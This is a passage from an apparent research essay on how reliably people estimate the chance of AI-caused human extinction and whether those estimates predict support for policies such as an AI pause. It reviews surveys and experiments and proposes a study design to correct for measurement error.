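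If the arguments could only raise estimates, the 15% of people who lowered theirs did so by mistake. People should err upwards as often as downwards, so of the 20% who raised their estimates, roughly 15% would also have done so by mistake, and only about 5% of all people would have changed their minds. But an argument can also lower an estimate for good reason. One of the eleven arguments was that experts give extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, and it was the least effective at raising estimates. A commenter suggested that people who had started above 5% moved towards the experts' figure.

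The share of people who changed their answer isn't enough to work out reliability, which also depends on how far they moved. If the 35% had each picked a new number at random, the correlation between the two rounds would be about 0.65. If most had moved by a point or two, it would be close to 1. AI Impacts published the data, so someone could calculate the actual correlation. But it would probably overstate reliability, because people can remember a number they typed a few minutes earlier.

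The response format affected both the answers and how often they changed. People who used the slider changed their answers more often, both up and down, presumably because it's hard to stop a slider in the same place twice. A move from 48% to 51% counts as a change but would hardly affect a correlation. People who clicked buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed, which is surprising because a change from 10% to 20% doesn't show up when the 5–25% button covers both.

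Buttons can also exaggerate a change. The researchers counted each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, which is about 2% for 1–5% and 11% for 5–25%. Someone who wavers between 4% and 6% can therefore appear to have changed their estimate fivefold.

People who saw buttons also started with substantially lower estimates. Young thought the "<1%" and "1–5%" buttons made small answers seem more acceptable. Each person used only one format, so the poll can't show whether the buttons also changed which people gave higher estimates than others.

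### The argument about music

One of the eleven arguments was a control. It claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, although the researchers introduced it, like the rest, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from last at raising estimates but was the third most compelling. All the arguments scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 on average.

The people who read about music provide the closest thing to a test of whether people give the same answer twice. Music production has nothing to do with extinction, so most of their changes should be noise. The test is imperfect, because they had just read that AI might threaten humanity and could remember their first answer. The group was also small. If the 500 people were split evenly, only about 45 read the music argument, so if 35% of them changed their answer, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere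 from about 21% to 49%. The researchers don't report this group's figure separately, but they say the music argument looked much like the others overall. That suggests many of the changes in the other groups were noise as well.

Some of the changes in people's estimates were responses to what they read rather than noise. In a first round of 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided split only about once in 80 tries. The main poll's difference was smaller, with 20% raising their estimates and 15% lowering them, and could be a coincidence.

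Some answers are hard to make sense of. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, asks 300 Americans at a time to list three events that could cause human extinction. In its latest round, 24% mentioned AI. Otto, who posts the group's results, warns that some of these answers are also "obviously self-inconsistent" and that not everyone takes the questions seriously.

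Careless answers can bias a correlation in either direction. People who click at random weaken it, while people who drag every slider to the far right strengthen it, because they give a high estimate and strong support without thinking about either.

### How repeatable other probability answers are

Researchers have repeated probability questions on other subjects, with mixed results.

| What people answered | Who | Gap | Repeatability |
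|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share returns and economic growth | Vanguard clients | Two months or more | 40% to 60% of the variation stayed with the person |
| Risk of death they would accept to avoid poor health | 21 people in Lebanon | 3 to 4 weeks | 0.67 |
| A probability about young people with autism | 3 experts | 4.5 months | 0.22 |

The best evidence comes from the investors, because so many were surveyed. Giglio and colleagues surveyed Vanguard's clients every two months and found that some were persistently optimistic and others pessimistic. The remaining variation in their answers is partly error and partly real changes of mind, so the reliability of a single answer is probably at least about 0.4 to 0.6.

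In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, people imagined living in a state of health and chose between that and a gamble that would end in either full health or death. When they ranked the states again a few weeks later, all 21 still put the best state first, but six reversed the order of two of the worst. Something similar may happen with extinction estimates, with very worried people staying at the top of the ranking while those nearer the bottom swap places.

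The experts' figure is almost useless, since its margin of error runs from below zero to 1. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* reports that, of the three, one skipped questions in the second round and the other two contradicted their earlier answers. Still, this shows that specialists can struggle to repeat an unfamiliar probability judgment.

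Zhu and colleagues measured how accurate 1,147 people's forecasts were. Accuracy in the first and fifth surveys correlated at 0.26 when people gave probabilities and at 0.58 when they gave quantiles. These correlations measure how consistent people's accuracy was, not how repeatable their forecasts were. The formats were also swapped between the two surveys, so each correlation seems to compare different sets of questions. Zhu and colleagues also found that quantiles confused people more often than probabilities did.

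Suppose extinction estimates are about as repeatable as the investors' or the Lebanese patients' answers, with a reliability between 0.4 and 0.67, and policy views have a reliability of 0.7, as in the earlier invented survey. A true correlation of 0.6 would then be measured as 0.32 to 0.41. The estimates would have to be far noisier to reduce it to 0.15. They may be, since investors have reason to think about share prices and few people have reason to think about extinction, but nobody has shown that they are.

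### When one mood affects both answers

Random error weakens a correlation, but an error that affects both answers can create one. For example, a gloomy mood on the day of the interview, perhaps caused by a frightening article, can raise both a person's estimate and their support for a ban.

The effect needn't be large to matter. If mood accounts for a share *a* of the variation in estimates and a share *b* of the variation in support, and nothing else links estimates to support, the correlation between them is √(a × b). If both shares are 15%, the correlation is 0.15, the same as in the earlier invented survey.

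A second interview a month later can show whether people's moods inflate the correlation. If moods have changed by then, the same mood will no longer affect both the estimates from the first interview and the support scores from the second. If the correlation were 0.15 within one interview and 0.10 across the two, about a third of the apparent link would have come from the day on which people answered.

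Repeating an interview won't remove lasting distortions. People who agree with whatever the interviewer proposes will do so again next month, as will people who use the top of every scale. Pollsters can reduce the effect of the tendency to agree by asking half the respondents whether they support a law and the other half whether they oppose it. A general dislike of AI also lasts, although it's a real attitude rather than an error. Only an experiment can show whether changing the estimate would change the policy view.

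### What changed at a Harvard event

Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed an audience before and after a public event in March 2026. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

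According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 29 of the 89 people raised their estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

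Prior knowledge made a clear difference. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. If the first group's changes had been random, about as many people would have lowered their estimate as raised it. People whose estimates move 12 points on average in an hour don't have very settled beliefs, so a low correlation between interviews a month apart could partly reflect real changes of mind.

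The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%, or about 11 more people. Kestin and Soares don't report whether those people were the ones who had raised their estimates, although their matched answers would show it. Nearly everyone agreed from the start, so even a perfect measure of belief couldn't have predicted much.

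We can't conclude that higher estimates made people give the issue more priority. There was no comparison group, so we can't separate the effects of Soares's arguments, the atmosphere in the room and answering the same questions twice. The audience might also have felt some pressure to agree with him, and he was reporting on how well his own talk had worked.

### Experiments that change beliefs

Random error is much less of a problem in a large experiment. If researchers randomly choose who reads an article, the errors in each group's answers mostly cancel out, and the difference between the groups' averages shows the article's effect. Dividing the effect on policy support by the effect on probability estimates then gives the size of the link without any correction for noise. But this is valid only if the article affects policy views solely by changing people's probability estimates.

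The Existential Risk Observatory's studies don't meet that condition and have no comparison groups. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the US and the Netherlands. After participants read an article or watched a video about AI risk, their mean estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven news items on Americans and also asked about policy. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that the mean estimate rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share saying yes to a six-month pause by AI labs rose from 24% to 39%, and the share saying yes to a government moratorium from 22% to 35%.

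Averaged over the seven news items, the estimate rose by nearly 8 points and support for a lab pause by 15, or about 2 points of support for each point of the estimate. If that held in general, raising someone's estimate from 5% to 50% would make them 90 points more likely to say yes. No survey suggests a link anywhere near that strong, so the news items probably also changed people's minds in other ways. Support was highest, at 54%, among people who had watched the CNN or CNBC item, and both titles said that AI needed a pause. After one Fox News item, fewer people said yes to a pause although the mean estimate had gone up. With 50 people per item, that could be chance.

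*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a better design, from Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One read nothing, and the other three each read a frightening, hopeful or mixed article about catastrophic AI risk.

The frightening article did the most to raise people's ratings of the risk and their support for a six-month pause. Among those who read it, 9% called existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% in the control group. But support for a federal regulator rose in all three groups that read an article and was highest after the hopeful one, though the increases didn't differ significantly. Johanna thinks this is partly because the hopeful article convinced people that regulation could work.

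So support for a pause followed beliefs about the risk, while support for a regulator depended at least as much on something else. This fits the argument that extinction estimates should predict support for a pause better than support for milder laws. But Johanna says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution. She also measured people's feelings right after they had read the article, and a shared mood, such as fear that fades within a week, can inflate a correlation.

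Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest experiments, with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

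The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31. That is about 3% of the scale's length, compared with 6% on the shorter scale. The rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The response format can therefore affect how large an experiment's effect appears, as well as the answers people give.

In their second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies. The main article doesn't report how the headlines affected that support, but the data are public, so others can check. The article shows that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups of answers. This is some evidence against the idea that one general dislike of AI determines everything people say about it.

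| Study | Randomly chosen comparison group | Beliefs | Policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard event | No | Mean estimate up from 50.5% to 56.9% | Strong agreement on priority up from 73% to 85% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | No | Mean estimate up 4 to 11 points | Yes to a lab pause up from 24% to 39% |
| Johanna | Yes | Risk ratings up most after the frightening article | Pause: up most after the frightening article. Regulator: up after all three |
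| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Rated capacity for existential risk up 0.25 to 0.28 out of 5 | Measured, but not in the main article |

A cleaner experiment would tell people about the probability of extinction without mentioning laws. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear either that AI experts put the chance at 3% or that superforecasters put it at 0.38%, then ask both groups about a pause in AI development. Some people might repeat the figure without believing it, so the researchers should also ask them to rate the risk in words and survey them again a week later.

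If the information changed the average estimate by 7 percentage points, and support rose by 1 point out of 10 for every 10 percentage points, the groups would differ in support by 0.7 points. With a standard deviation of 3 in support scores, about 290 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If support rose by only 0.4 points for every 10 percentage points, the study would need about 1,800 people per group.

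If estimates rose and support didn't, that would be evidence against a causal link, though there might be another reason. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, which could stop them from acting on a risk they believe in.

### A study that could decide

The best test would combine a repeat interview with two response formats and an experiment. It could work as follows.

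1. Respondents take a short numeracy test.
2. They estimate the chance of AI extinction by 2100 as a typed percentage and as "1 in X" with reference events, in random order, with other questions in between. After each answer, they say whether it was an estimate or whether they didn't know the chances.
3. They rate their support for several measures, such as a pause, a licensing agency, liability for AI companies and more money for safety research. For half of them, the questions ask about opposition instead.
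4. They give their own cut-off. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* has wording for this, which asked 1,000 Americans for the smallest chance of extinction that would make reducing it society's highest priority.
5. A month later, they answer everything again with the formats in the opposite order. Only then does a random half read the information about probabilities, so that it can't affect the repeat answers.

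The two formats let researchers correct for measurement error without assuming a value for reliability. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed techniques for this in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, using repeated surveys of Caltech students who had a financial incentive to answer carefully. They repeated three classic experiments and found that correcting for measurement error changed the results substantially.

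This method uses covariance, which measures how much two sets of answers vary together. Random errors in the two formats are unrelated, so the covariance between the formats reflects only differences in belief. The covariance between one format and support for a law likewise reflects only the real link. Dividing the second covariance by the first gives the corrected slope, and swapping the formats gives another estimate of the same slope. Combining the two estimates avoids an arbitrary choice between formats.

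In the earlier example, the answers had a variance of 100, of which 40 came from differences in belief, and support rose by 0.1 for each point of belief. The raw slope is (0.1 × 40) / 100, or 0.04. The corrected slope is 4 / 40, which is the true 0.1. Shared errors would distort the corrected slope, as the next table shows.

| Errors | Covariance with support | Covariance between estimates | Corrected slope |
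|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 4 | 40 | 0.10 |
| People make the same mistake in both formats | 4 | 60 | 0.07 |
| Mood raises both estimates and support on the day | 6 | 45 | 0.13 |
| As above, but using estimates and support from different months | 4 | 40 | 0.10 |

The repeat interview corrects for mood, but not for mistakes that people repeat. Hana, who says 5% when she means one in a million, might say 1 in 20 in the other format because she converts her first answer. The numeracy test and the question about guessing help identify people like her, and the questions in between make it harder to convert an earlier answer from memory.

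The researchers should use a scale on which each step is a tenfold change. If the "1 in X" format divided everyone's estimate by 600,000, it would lower each answer by the same 5.8 steps and wouldn't affect the covariance. They would need to decide in advance how to handle answers of zero, which such a scale can't represent. With 2,000 people, an observed correlation of 0.15 and the reliabilities from the earlier invented survey, the corrected correlation would be 0.28, give or take about 0.08.

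Researchers could start with existing survey answers. The questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* includes an extinction slider and a question about pausing AI. It also asks how large an impact extinction would have and whether companies, governments or international bodies should manage the risks.

### What each view predicts

The proposed study would produce different patterns depending on which explanation is right.

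| View | Same format, a month apart | Percentage against "1 in X" | Corrected link with policy views | Other evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The format produces the number | Fairly similar | Very different order | Too unstable to estimate | Less numerate people follow the reference events most closely |
| A small percentage means "possible" | Similar | People who say 5% range from 1 in 20 to 1 in millions | Weak, but stronger among numerate people | The link is also stronger among people who say they made an estimate |
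| Error hides a real link | Often different | Often different | Much stronger than the raw link | Averaging a person's answers strengthens the link |
| The link is weak anyway | Similar | Similar order | Still weak | People's cut-offs predict support better than their estimates do |
| Experts' estimates are sound | Similar for experts, less so for the public | Similar order for experts, less so for the public | Stronger for experts | Experts' "1 in X" answers stay close to their percentages |

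Testing the claim about experts requires separate samples of AI researchers and superforecasters.

Comparing the second and third columns is the quickest way to tell the effect of question format from random error. If answers in the same format correlate at 0.7 a month apart, but the two formats correlate at only 0.2, then people answer consistently but their answers depend heavily on the format. If both figures are about 0.3, there is a lot of random error in either format. If both are about 0.8, random error can't be hiding much of the link with policy views, and an observed correlation of 0.15 would be at most about 0.2 after correction.

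The results probably won't match one row exactly, because people may answer in different ways. The less numerate half of the sample could take their numbers from the question, while the other half could have settled beliefs that hardly affect their politics. The analysis should therefore report each group separately, and the researchers should publish their predictions before they collect any answers.

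The experiment would then help to interpret whatever link remains. Suppose the corrected correlation with support for a pause is 0.35. If people who lower their estimates after reading the superforecasters' figure still want a pause as much as before, a general dislike of AI would explain the link better than a belief about extinction. If their support for a pause falls with their estimates, and falls more than their support for liability, the belief itself probably explains some of the link.
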